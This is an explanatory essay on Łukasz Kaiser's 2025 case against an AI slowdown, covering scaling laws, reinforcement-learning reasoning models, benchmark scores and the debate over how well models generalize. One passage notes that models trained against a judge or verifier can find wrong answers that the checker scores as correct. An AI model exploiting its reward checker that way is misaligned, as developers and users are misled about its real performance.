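# Łukasz Kaiser's 2025 case that AI progress is not slowing

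## Who Łukasz Kaiser is and what the 2025 interviews answered

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The 2017 paper introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and almost every other large language model. Kaiser later helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. In late 2025, Kaiser argued in a talk and two long interviews that AI was not levelling off, as many commentators had decided over the summer that it was.

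Kaiser came to machine learning from logic. After a master's degree in Wrocław and a doctorate from RWTH Aachen in 2008, Kaiser held a tenured research post at Université Paris Diderot, working on logic and automata theory (the mathematics of abstract computing machines). In *Learning Powerful Models*, Kaiser (2025) told OpenAI's community forum that one can leave automata theory for a few years and find the open problems still open. Kaiser joined Google in late 2013 and worked in the Google Brain research group on the Transformer, on TensorFlow (a widely used software library for building neural networks) and, in 2019, on systems that learn to play Atari games. Kaiser's seven co-authors on the Transformer paper left to found companies, including Cohere and Character.AI, while Kaiser remained an employee and moved to OpenAI in 2021, if the year in TeamDay's short profile, *Lukasz Kaiser*,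 is correct.

By August 2026, Kaiser had apparently left OpenAI. The podcast page for Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are* introduces Kaiser as a former Google Brain and OpenAI researcher. Pathway (2026), a startup's funding announcement of 11 August, also describes Kaiser's work at OpenAI as past. Neither source gives a departure date or a new employer, but according to the announcement, Kaiser now advises Pathway on its research plans.

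### Four terms

Building a language model starts with pre-training. The model processes a very large collection of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss.

A scaling law says how fast the loss falls as the whole enterprise grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss L falls as a power of the computing power C that goes into training, roughly L ∝ C^(−0.05), provided that model size and data grow along with it. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. So a tenfold increase buys an 11 per cent reduction, and the next 11 per cent costs tenfold again. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. An optimist can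 call it dependable progress and a pessimist can call it diminishing returns, and both are reading the graph correctly. (The law also concerns prediction error only. How much a given drop in error improves a model's mathematics or its legal drafting is a separate matter.)

Data is the other constraint. Early scaling work raised hopes that bigger models would need less text. Kaiser told the forum that later work corrected this and showed that training data has to grow nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. The supply of text on the internet does not grow to meet that need.

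A reasoning model is usually the same Transformer, except that it can generate text for its own use, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Ordinary training can't shape this text directly because it relies on outputs that change smoothly as the parameters are adjusted, and choosing one word over another is a discrete jump. Developers use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each final answer, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. The method therefore needs verifiable data, meaning problems with answers that a person or program can mark right or wrong.

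The chain of thought can also include calls to outside tools. Kaiser gave the example of asking for the San Francisco zoo's opening hours. A plain Transformer can answer only if it memorized the hours in training, and they may have changed since. A reasoning model can search the web and read the zoo's page. Once it has learned to do this from a few examples, it can do the same for any zoo.

Kaiser counts the reasoning model as a new kind of model, and his argument reflects his background in automata theory. He compares models by how much memory they can use and how much work they can do on an input of n words. A recurrent neural network, the type that came before the Transformer, carries a fixed amount of memory from word to word and does work proportional to n. A Transformer keeps every earlier word available, so its memory grows with n and its work with n². A reasoning model's memory grows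 with the length of its chain of thought, and its work with the square of that length. The model can lengthen the chain when a problem is hard, so the chain has no fixed maximum length in principle, though memory and cost limit it in practice.

The last term is the S-curve, a pattern of progress that starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens. Early on the curve, growth looks almost exactly exponential, and data from that part are of very little help in predicting where the top is. Kaiser's argument depends on judging where two technologies are on their curves.

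### The slowdown claims

Expectations for AI were high at the start of 2025. Wiblin (2026), who hosts an interview podcast, recalls that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had set off a wave of forecasts that transformative AI was close. In the second half of the year, forecasters pushed their dates back, to later than they had been before reasoning models existed. This is odd because reasoning models were a real gain, so a forecaster who now expected a longer wait than in mid-2024 must have either learned something discouraging since then or followed the mood. Wiblin suggests mood, confusion and a run of unexpected research results as possible explanations. Forecasters had at least one good reason to revise, because the new method had helped mainly where answers can be checked, and it was unclear how far the gains would spread.

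The mood turned most visibly in August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 7th, more than two years after GPT-4, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. The launch presentation included charts with bars of the wrong height. On the first day, the component that sends each question to a fast or slow model malfunctioned. Users who had lost access to the older GPT-4o complained so loudly that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. GPT-5 scored better than its predecessors, but much of the improvement since GPT-4 had already reached the public in o1 and o3, and people waiting for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did not see one at launch.

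Within a week Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, drew the general conclusion in a *New Yorker* essay, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued, roughly, that following the scaling law had produced GPT-3 and GPT-4, and investors had come to count on it to keep holding, but larger pre-training runs then began to disappoint. The companies turned to post-training, the refinement of a model after pre-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Newport compared this to tuning a car, which improves it but leaves the owner with the same car. If he is right, benchmark scores can keep rising slowly while the underlying ability stalls.

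The premise about pre-training had support within the field. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, had told a research conference in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet. He returned to the theme in an interview on 25 November 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divided recent history into an age of scaling, which was now ending, and a new age of research.

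Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding researchers, made a different complaint. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 17 October 2025), he argued that the industry should expect a "Decade of Agents", since current models lack too many abilities to work as dependable assistants. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people in all areas.) He also called reinforcement learning terrible, but added that everything else is much worse. His objection is that a single verdict at the end of a long attempt gives little information about the steps that led to it. If the final answer is right, training rewards the wrong turns along with the good steps.

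Newport and Karpathy often appeared together in the coverage as sceptics, but their claims differ. Newport thought improvement was stalling. Karpathy thought a great deal of work was left, which is compatible with steady and even rapid progress for ten years. Kaiser contradicts Newport, but disagrees with Karpathy only about the speed of progress and how much more reinforcement learning can improve models.

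### Kaiser's three appearances

Kaiser gave the OpenAI Forum talk on 6 October 2025, with Natalie Cone of OpenAI as host. The lecture was about how to think about the field and did not address the slowdown claims by name. Its central question was whether machines can learn from less data. Kaiser gave the example of a driverless car that could take Kaiser around San Francisco but not across the bridge to Berkeley, though any person with that much practice in the city could drive anywhere in California. Kaiser answered that learning from less data requires computationally more powerful models, and that the history of the field is a series of efforts to make such models trainable. Reasoning models are the latest step.

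The second appearance was a long video interview with Jon Hernandez, who runs a podcast about AI. Press reports drew on the interview by 14 November, so at least part of it was probably public by then. Some listings are dated 19 and 23 December, which appear to be the dates of later postings. According to a listing titled *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google*, the subjects ranged from the shortage of processors and energy to whether a new AI winter is coming, meaning a collapse of progress, interest and funding. Kaiser's main claim was that no winter was coming and that a very sharp improvement within a year or two was more likely.

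Matt Turck, a venture investor, released the third conversation on the *MAD Podcast* on 26 November, one day after Sutskever's interview. In it, Kaiser responded directly to claims of a slowdown and stated his thesis most concisely. He argued that AI capability grows along a smooth exponential made up of successive S-curves, one for each method, and that pre-training is high on its curve while reasoning is still low on its own. TeamDay's summary of an interview with Kaiser reports the same contrast, describing reasoning as a young paradigm still on the steep part of its curve. It adds that reasoning models learn from about a tenth of the data.

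Kaiser concedes more to the critics than his optimistic tone suggests. He accepts a good part of Newport's premise when he says that pre-training is high on its curve. They disagree about what follows, where Kaiser makes two separate bets. The first is that reasoning has a long way to climb, which is hard to establish from early data for the reason given above. The second is that another method will arrive before reasoning flattens too. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades in the same way, as engineers replaced one manufacturing technique with another. That record is encouraging, but nothing guaranteed those replacements, and it doesn't explain how the next AI method would come about.

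### An insider with an interest

Kaiser knew things in 2025 that Newport could not, because staff at a laboratory see projections and training runs in progress, and use models before the public does. He described an internal check, from the period between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which indicated that increasing size alone would be a ruinously expensive way to master even primary-school mathematics. So people at OpenAI had run into something like the wall years before newspapers wrote about it, and had looked for a way around it. Work on reasoning models began a few years before the first release in September 2024. For the people doing it, this was one long project, though it looked from outside like a stall and then a sudden rescue. That gives some support to Kaiser's picture of overlapping curves.

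It also creates a problem for outsiders, because much of this evidence is private. Kaiser's employer had a large financial stake in the conclusion. In October 2025 OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, which makes sense only if the models keep getting much better. Whatever shares Kaiser himself held, no senior researcher at OpenAI was a neutral witness on whether AI had peaked. The forum was also OpenAI's own, and the audience's questions were friendly.

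The best reason to take Kaiser seriously anyway is how many limitations Kaiser admitted in the talk. Kaiser said reasoning models could learn only from verifiable data and called this the key issue still holding the field back. For example, no checker can mark ChatGPT right or wrong on holding a conversation in a bar or telling a joke that suits a particular audience. Kaiser also said that the models are slow because they generate their reasoning one token at a time, that a long chain of thought uses up expensive memory, and that reinforcement learning works only on a model that pre-training has already made fairly capable. Nor was there a good theory of why some models are easy to train and others are not. These admissions run against Kaiser's interest, so they deserve more credit than the forecasts do.

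Kaiser also had an outside interest in a possible successor to the Transformer. Pathway's *Media kit* lists him among the investors and advisers of the company, which argues that the Transformer is the wrong design. In an August 2026 announcement, Pathway claimed that brute-force scaling had hit a structural wall. *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (The Neuron, 2026) describes a May 2026 event at which Pathway had Kaiser and three other researchers debate whether Transformers should remain the leading architecture. Backing a possible successor is consistent with a belief in successive S-curves, but it also meant that Kaiser stood to gain if progress with Transformers flattened.

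Kaiser remained optimistic about AI progress after leaving OpenAI. Unsupervised Learning describes him as a daily user of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, who reports a tenfold gain in research productivity but still doubts whether Transformers can generalize as people do. His continued optimism is imperfect evidence that his views didn't depend on his salary, because former employees often keep their shares.

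## First case: mathematics scores from larger models and from reasoning models

Kaiser began his case against a plateau by conceding to the forum that each further gain from making Transformers bigger costs far more than the last. Making them bigger still works, he said, because the error keeps falling in a straight line. He used one mathematics test to show how high the cost gets and another to show a way to avoid it.

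### The arithmetic of the scaling law

The scaling law is L = aC^(−α), where L is the error, C is the computing power, a is a constant that depends on the set-up, and α determines how fast L falls as C grows. With α at about 0.05, a tenfold increase in C gives the 11 per cent cut in error described earlier. Halving the error requires increasing C by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

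Halving the error again takes another factor of a million in computing power. The law holds through both steps, since multiplying computing power by the same factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. Returns still diminish, because the second halving takes a million times as much computing power as the first and removes half as much error.

Better algorithms help less than one might hope. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that a year of algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed by a factor of about three but does not change the exponent, so the whole line shifts but stays as shallow as before.

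The law also covers only pre-training. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the only clear laws relate model size and the amount of pre-training text of a fixed kind to the error on held-out text of that kind. The industry has since used "scaling" for better data, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought as well. These may all work, but the pre-training law is not evidence for Kaiser's claim that reasoning has much more improvement ahead.

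### The GSM8K projection

OpenAI's early internal check on primary-school mathematics used GSM8K, a collection of word problems. Kaiser recalled that the models of the time solved about 35 per cent of them, and that the trend suggested reaching 60 per cent would take a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion). By his account, the internet did not hold enough text to train a model that large.

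Kaiser was one of the twelve people who introduced the test, so his recollection can be checked against their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They collected 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, all of which a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 7,500 training problems, plotted the test score against the logarithm of model size, and extended the line. It reached 80 per cent at 10^16 parameters, which is ten thousand trillion.

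This is a different point from Kaiser's, but the two roughly agree. If the 175-billion-parameter model scored 35 per cent, the same line reaches 60 per cent at about 77 trillion parameters. Kaiser's "hundreds of trillions" is a few times higher, a small difference for an extrapolation that Cobbe and colleagues called naive.

Two other results in the paper pointed towards reasoning models. When the team trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without writing out its steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. And when they trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions, the 6-billion-parameter system slightly beat the 175-billion-parameter model answering alone. The verifier was worth about a thirtyfold increase in size. (It had limits: beyond about 400 attempts the scores fell, probably because the search was turning up wrong solutions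 that fooled the verifier.)

The projection, though, failed as a forecast before any reasoning model was on sale. OpenAI reported 92 per cent on GSM8K for GPT-4 in March 2023, and no credible estimate of GPT-4's size comes near hundreds of trillions of parameters. By September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* announced o1, frontier models did so well on GSM8K that it no longer distinguished between them. Kaiser moves straight from the failure of size to the success of reasoning models, and omits that ordinary pre-trained models made most of the gain once they were better trained and wrote out their steps. The projection supports the narrower claim that increasing size alone was a very poor way to improve arithmetic.

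### How a reasoning model is trained

In reasoning models, training can improve the written steps. OpenAI has not published its training method, but the open versions are simple enough to follow. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six of them in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

Training a reasoning model starts with a pre-trained model and a problem whose answer is known. The model writes, say, eight separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer. A checker gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt with the group. In GRPO, a common method, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.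 The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in the successful chains more probable and the words in the failed ones less probable. It repeats this with other problems hundreds or thousands of times.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why Kaiser said that training has to begin from a pre-trained model that already has some ability to reason. A randomly initialized network would practically never succeed even once.

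The same procedure can reward a chain that includes a web search, which is why the model in Kaiser's zoo example needs fewer training examples. To learn to search, it needs a few ordinary cases and some harder ones, such as a website in another language or a first search that finds nothing. The number of examples depends on how varied the searches are, and hardly at all on how many zoos there are.

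### The AIME scores

Kaiser cited scores on the AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, as evidence that the method works. He gave scores of about 13 per cent for GPT-4o, 56 for o1-preview, 83 for o1 and "90 something" for the models of late 2025. He said that reaching 80 had felt very, very hard before o1.

The first three numbers come from OpenAI's September 2024 post. They are majority-vote scores, meaning that the model answered each problem 64 times and its most common answer counted. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* says that readers of OpenAI's charts often miss this detail. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI reported an average of 12 per cent for GPT-4o and 74 per cent for o1; o1-preview scored about 45 per cent. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 scored 93 per cent.

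The like-for-like jump is therefore from 12 to 74 per cent, too large to plausibly be an artefact of how samples were counted. Some later scores were achieved with tools, meaning the model could use a computer during the exam. A chart that OpenAI published for its open-weight gpt-oss models shows o3 scoring 95.2 per cent on the 2024 exam and 98.4 per cent on the 2025 exam with tools. GPT-5 scored 94.6 per cent on the 2025 exam without tools. These scores were so close to 100 per cent that the AIME could measure little further improvement.

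### How much less data

Kaiser took these scores as evidence that a computationally stronger model learns more from less data. GPT-4o, trained on more or less the whole internet, scored 13 per cent. Some reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, with what he called "just a little data", then raised the score to 80 or 90 per cent. He saw the same pattern in the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks.

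The size of the saving in data is unclear. TeamDay's figure of a tenth is a saving of one order of magnitude, while the contrast in the forum talk between the internet and a modest set of problems implies several. Which is right depends on what one counts.

In one training run, for example, Yue and colleagues used 2,000 competition problems to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score on unseen problems of the same kind from 10 to 28 per cent. That is a tiny amount of data compared with a pre-training collection. But at each of 450 steps, the model wrote eight attempts at each of 128 problems, and each attempt could be up to 8,192 tokens long, for a total of up to 3.8 billion tokens of its own text. It had also already been pre-trained on text from the internet. The method therefore greatly reduces the number of human-made problems needed, but not the total amount of data the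 finished model learned from.

*LIMO* (2025) fits this reading. A small, carefully chosen set of worked solutions improved a model's mathematics more than NuminaMath, a far larger collection, did. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned most of the mathematics. The second stage of training therefore needs little data, which matters a good deal in practice. The result isn't yet evidence that the model learns mathematics from as little data as a person does.

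### What reinforcement learning costs

The most detailed objection to Kaiser's optimism concerns computing power. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord compared the two charts that OpenAI released with o1. One shows the AIME score rising with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the computing power used for thinking when the model answers. Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic axis, but the training line is half as steep. A hundredfold increase in computing power for thinking raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase for training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, and at that rate, raising it from 20 to 80 would take a 10,000-fold increase.

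Ord checked this against a later chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the score from about 26 to 88. He also estimated that it would take around a million times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training.

Reasoning models improved so fast because spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised the total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two stages cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total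 by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In October, Ord expected one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5. The later paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two".

This challenges Kaiser's argument that reasoning models are on the steep early part of a curve. Ord agrees that progress has been steep, but attributes this to the small amount of computation used at the start. Kaiser is also considering how efficiently reinforcement learning uses human-made data, while Ord is considering how efficiently it uses computing power, and the method can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever also said that reinforcement learning produces relatively little learning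 for the computation it uses. This is awkward for Kaiser's case because TeamDay reports that he regards processors and energy as the ultimate bottleneck.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin. The second point is hard to dispute. The AIME was the only test for which Ord knew of such training curves from OpenAI, and the curves he used cover two models. He also cites GPT-5 as support, but this assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

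The GSM8K episode is a further reason for caution, because there too a straight line on a logarithmic axis implied that the next level was out of reach, and then a change of method made the line irrelevant. AI systems went on to prove long-open conjectures in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with only one or two jumps remaining, although outsiders can't tell how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning. Ord's slope may well be right for the method he measured, but it is weaker evidence about what laboratories would do next.

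### Small models for a large audience

The company pays for a reasoning model's thinking every time a user asks a question. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models used chains of thought about 30 times longer than their predecessors' answers. A service with hundreds of millions of users therefore has a strong reason to make each token cheap.

Kaiser's second explanation for the apparent stagnation starts with OpenAI's need to serve more than 800 million people, which TeamDay reports the company was balancing against training the largest models it could. One way to do both is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's behaviour. The public then uses the small model and may mistake its limits, which result from a decision about cost, for the limits of what AI can do.

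Kaiser's explanation is plausible but hard to check from outside. OpenAI began selling one much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, and withdrew it from its API within five months. This supports his point about cost. But many users found GPT-4.5 only modestly better than the models they already had, so it gives little reason to think the laboratories were hiding a large increase in model size.

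### Whether the training adds new abilities

Another challenge concerns what reinforcement learning teaches a model. Yue and colleagues gave the original model and its trained version many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On this measure, called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, a capable but unreliable model can score high. A model that solves a problem in one of every hundred attempts on average has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256.

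With one attempt, the trained models won easily. With tens or hundreds, the originals caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and visual problems alike. The run on 2,000 competition problems shows the pattern on unseen problems:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
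| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the chains of thought for the hardest problems and usually found at least one sound solution, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

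The first half of the conclusion is better supported than the second. Three of the six algorithms compared left the 256-attempt score on unseen problems very slightly above the original model's. There was narrowing in the longer run above, but only by a few points.

On long problems, there is little difference between improving an existing ability and creating a new one. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If its reliability on each step rises to 95 per cent, it will complete the task more than a third of the time. The original model could sometimes do each step, but nobody could have used it for the whole task.

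The other weakness is scale, since the models had at most 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than o3. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually produce a model that surpasses the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds directly to them, arguing that a trained model can do so when the problems follow a curriculum. The idea makes sense given how the rewards work, because a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on all eight attempts and so needs easier problems that bring the hard ones within reach.

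Yue and colleagues found one method, distillation, that clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the original model at every number of attempts tested. The small models that Kaiser blamed for the appearance of stagnation can therefore learn abilities they would have struggled to discover themselves, as long as someone has first built a larger model to train them on.

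Kaiser told the forum that making models bigger had turned out to be very useful because it supplied the starting point for reinforcement learning. If pre-training also supplies the solutions that reinforcement learning picks out, as Yue and colleagues concluded, then how far reasoning models can improve depends partly on pre-training. A real stall in pre-training would therefore have weakened Kaiser's forecast more than the picture of separate curves for pre-training and reasoning suggests.

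## Second case: a children's puzzle and the dispute over generalization

The first reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics and programming, so their AIME scores are weak evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar material. In the *MAD Podcast* interview, Kaiser gave an example that counts against his case. In an exercise from a five-year-old's mathematics book, the child has to say, roughly, whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even. Kaiser said the best models still got it wrong.

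A model has to see the dots correctly and then work out their parity (whether their number is odd or even), and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Language models can get parity wrong even in plain text, so the obvious explanation, that the model misread the picture, may be wrong. *The case for zero-error horizons in trustworthy LLMs* reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could not compute the parity of the string 11000, which contains two 1s.

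Theory explains part of this. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory for parity, because it can start at "even" and flip at every 1. A Transformer that answers immediately keeps no running tally. Its attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the string, so each symbol tends to have less effect as the string grows, but changing any one symbol reverses the correct answer. Michael Hahn proved a limit of this kind in 2020. A Transformer can therefore do worse than a recurrent network on this task, even though it ranks higher on Kaiser's scale of memory and work.

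A chain of thought supplies the missing tally, since the model can write "odd" or "even" after each symbol. It can also write a short program to do the counting. Neither helps much with a picture if the model has misread where the dots are. (Five symbols are also too few for Hahn's limit to explain much. The likelier cause of the 11000 error is that the model answered without working it out.)

### What Kaiser thought was missing

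Kaiser's example of the driverless car that couldn't reach Berkeley came from a similar moment of doubt. He had gone to hear a robotics professor who has long used the same slide to ask where our self-driving cars are. Kaiser wanted to laugh, because he had just taken one to the metro in San Francisco. Then he realized that the car could not have driven him over the bridge to the lecture.

The example is weaker evidence about generalization than it sounds, because regulators and the operator's own caution also determine where a driverless taxi may go. In November 2025, California's motor vehicle department approved a much larger area, including the East Bay, for Waymo, which runs San Francisco's main driverless taxi service. This doesn't undermine Kaiser's underlying complaint that the cars need far more practice than a person does.

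Kaiser cared about generalization mainly because of science. A model preparing for programming contests can practise on 100,000 earlier examples, but a mathematician may have only three or four papers about the objects they are studying. A system that needs 100,000 examples will be least useful in the newest areas of research.

Reasoning models reduce that need only where a checker exists, and the conversation in Kaiser's bar example has none. To take part, ChatGPT would have to remember what an old friend likes, take in what someone it met an hour ago has said, and find something that suits them both. Pre-training gives a model some of this ability by imitation, and Kaiser said he was always impressed by how much better models turn out than a random sample of their training data would suggest. Reinforcement learning could improve the model further, but only if something could score the conversation.

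One possible fix is to have a second model do the scoring. The risk is that training then favours whatever that model rates highly, just as a long search in the GSM8K work found wrong solutions that the verifier scored as correct. A judge model may give a high score to a joke that people don't find funny. Kaiser said that researchers had many good ideas for getting past the need for verifiable data, but did not yet know which was best. He hoped that the boundary between pre-training and reinforcement learning would become a slider, letting developers choose how much of each to use. For now they can't move it far, because most of the text used in pre-training has no right answer to check.

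The slowness Kaiser had admitted would also be a handicap in the bar. During training, a Transformer can process every word of a text at once, but extra processors do little to shorten the wait for a single chain of thought. Kaiser showed the forum a model that had thought for 23 minutes about one Olympiad problem. That is impressive in mathematics, but it is far too long to wait for a reply in conversation.

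An audience member asked Kaiser what the main bottlenecks were and how he expected to overcome them in the next two to five years. Kaiser doubted that the solution lay in the architecture, the design of the network itself. He thought it mattered more how a system learns its chains of thought, including what it is rewarded for and how credit is divided among the steps. Karpathy's complaint about reinforcement learning concerned the same problem of dividing credit.

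### Sutskever on why people generalize better

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and that this was obvious. He was puzzled that they still scored so well on difficult tests. He described asking a coding model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologizes and brings back the first. It can go back and forth between the two.

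Sutskever suspected that developers choose their reinforcement learning problems with the tests in mind. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said today's models are like the first student, but more extreme.

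The usual reply is that people have had a kind of pre-training too, through evolution. A student at the forum made the same comparison in a question to Kaiser, who said that the general recipe of pre-training followed by reinforcement learning might be enough if understood broadly. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. But reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them more robustly and from far fewer examples than models do. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, and that nobody yet knows how to build it.

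Sutskever suggested that part of the answer may be a value function, which estimates during an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a queen knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for checkmate. He thought that emotions might do this job for people, and that they are fairly simple. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* disputes at length that emotions are simple, on the grounds that they are incredibly complex and most people understand them poorly. If so, copying their function will be harder than he implied.

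Sutskever and Kaiser agree on a great deal. Sutskever's remark that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours complements Kaiser's Berkeley example. Kaiser built his forum talk around a picture he credits to Sutskever, of two circles that once seemed not to overlap: computationally powerful models and models that people know how to train. Kaiser said Sutskever's 2014 work on recurrent networks for translation first brought the two together. Sutskever's "age of research" also has a counterpart in the talk, where Kaiser said that much about reasoning remained to be discovered and that university groups could now contribute because they can start from openly released models.

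Kaiser and Sutskever disagree about what reasoning models have achieved. Kaiser regards them as a large step towards learning from less data. Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform the present methods, and he guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The training runs described earlier support both views, because they needed few problems written by people but a huge number of the model's own attempts, much like the student with 10,000 hours of practice.

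### Sutton's objection and Kaiser's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in September 2025, also in conversation with Patel. He argued that language models are a dead end because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton said a language model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback on whether what it said was right, so he thought it couldn't learn on the job.

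Kaiser took this up in the Hernandez interview. AI Podcast's *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025) lists a segment on whether reasoning models solve the problem Sutton raised. Kaiser doubted that Sutton had been talking about reasoning models. His doubt has some basis, because reasoning models do learn from the results of their own attempts, using a method descended from Sutton's work.

But the doubt is only partly justified, because Patel had raised the case of models trained to solve mathematics problems with Sutton directly. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of given assumptions is computation, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. Kaiser's reply also doesn't address the point about learning on the job. Once developers release a reasoning model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The model can use what a user tells it while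 the words remain in its context, the text it can attend to, but it starts later conversations from the same parameters.

Experiments comparing people with Transformers suggest that this distinction matters. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of Transformers the same rule-learning task. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether the learners could apply the rule to new cases or only recall old ones. People and Transformers responded in very similar ways. One difference was that only people did better when the diverse examples came early.

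Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* found a much wider gap. It compared people with language models that learned the same new material through fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters. The people generalized robustly, while the models largely failed to and were more influenced by prior expectations. The people who did best had actively looked for an efficient way to represent the material, which made the rest of it easier to learn.

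The two findings are compatible. A Transformer can learn a rule from examples in its prompt, given the right training, and still be poor at storing a new fact in its parameters and using it elsewhere. Sutton's objection is strongest against the second kind of learning. But both studies used simple, artificial tasks, and neither shows how much a long chain of thought would have helped.

### LeCun's case for another architecture

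Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also calls language models a dead end. Unsupervised Learning describes this as a contrarian thesis about human-level intelligence specifically, so it does not imply that the models are useless.

One of his arguments assumes that each token has a small, independent chance e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. The chance that all n tokens stay on course is then (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000. Reasoning models are good evidence against this version of the argument, because they produce chains of many thousands of tokens and still reach correct answers. They can detect and correct mistakes along the way, so the errors are neither independent nor final.

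LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model, but the child's data is rich in information about how objects move and what happens when one pushes them. This is a problem for Kaiser, whose talk rests on the idea that people need far less data than models do. But people blind from birth reason perfectly well, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters most.

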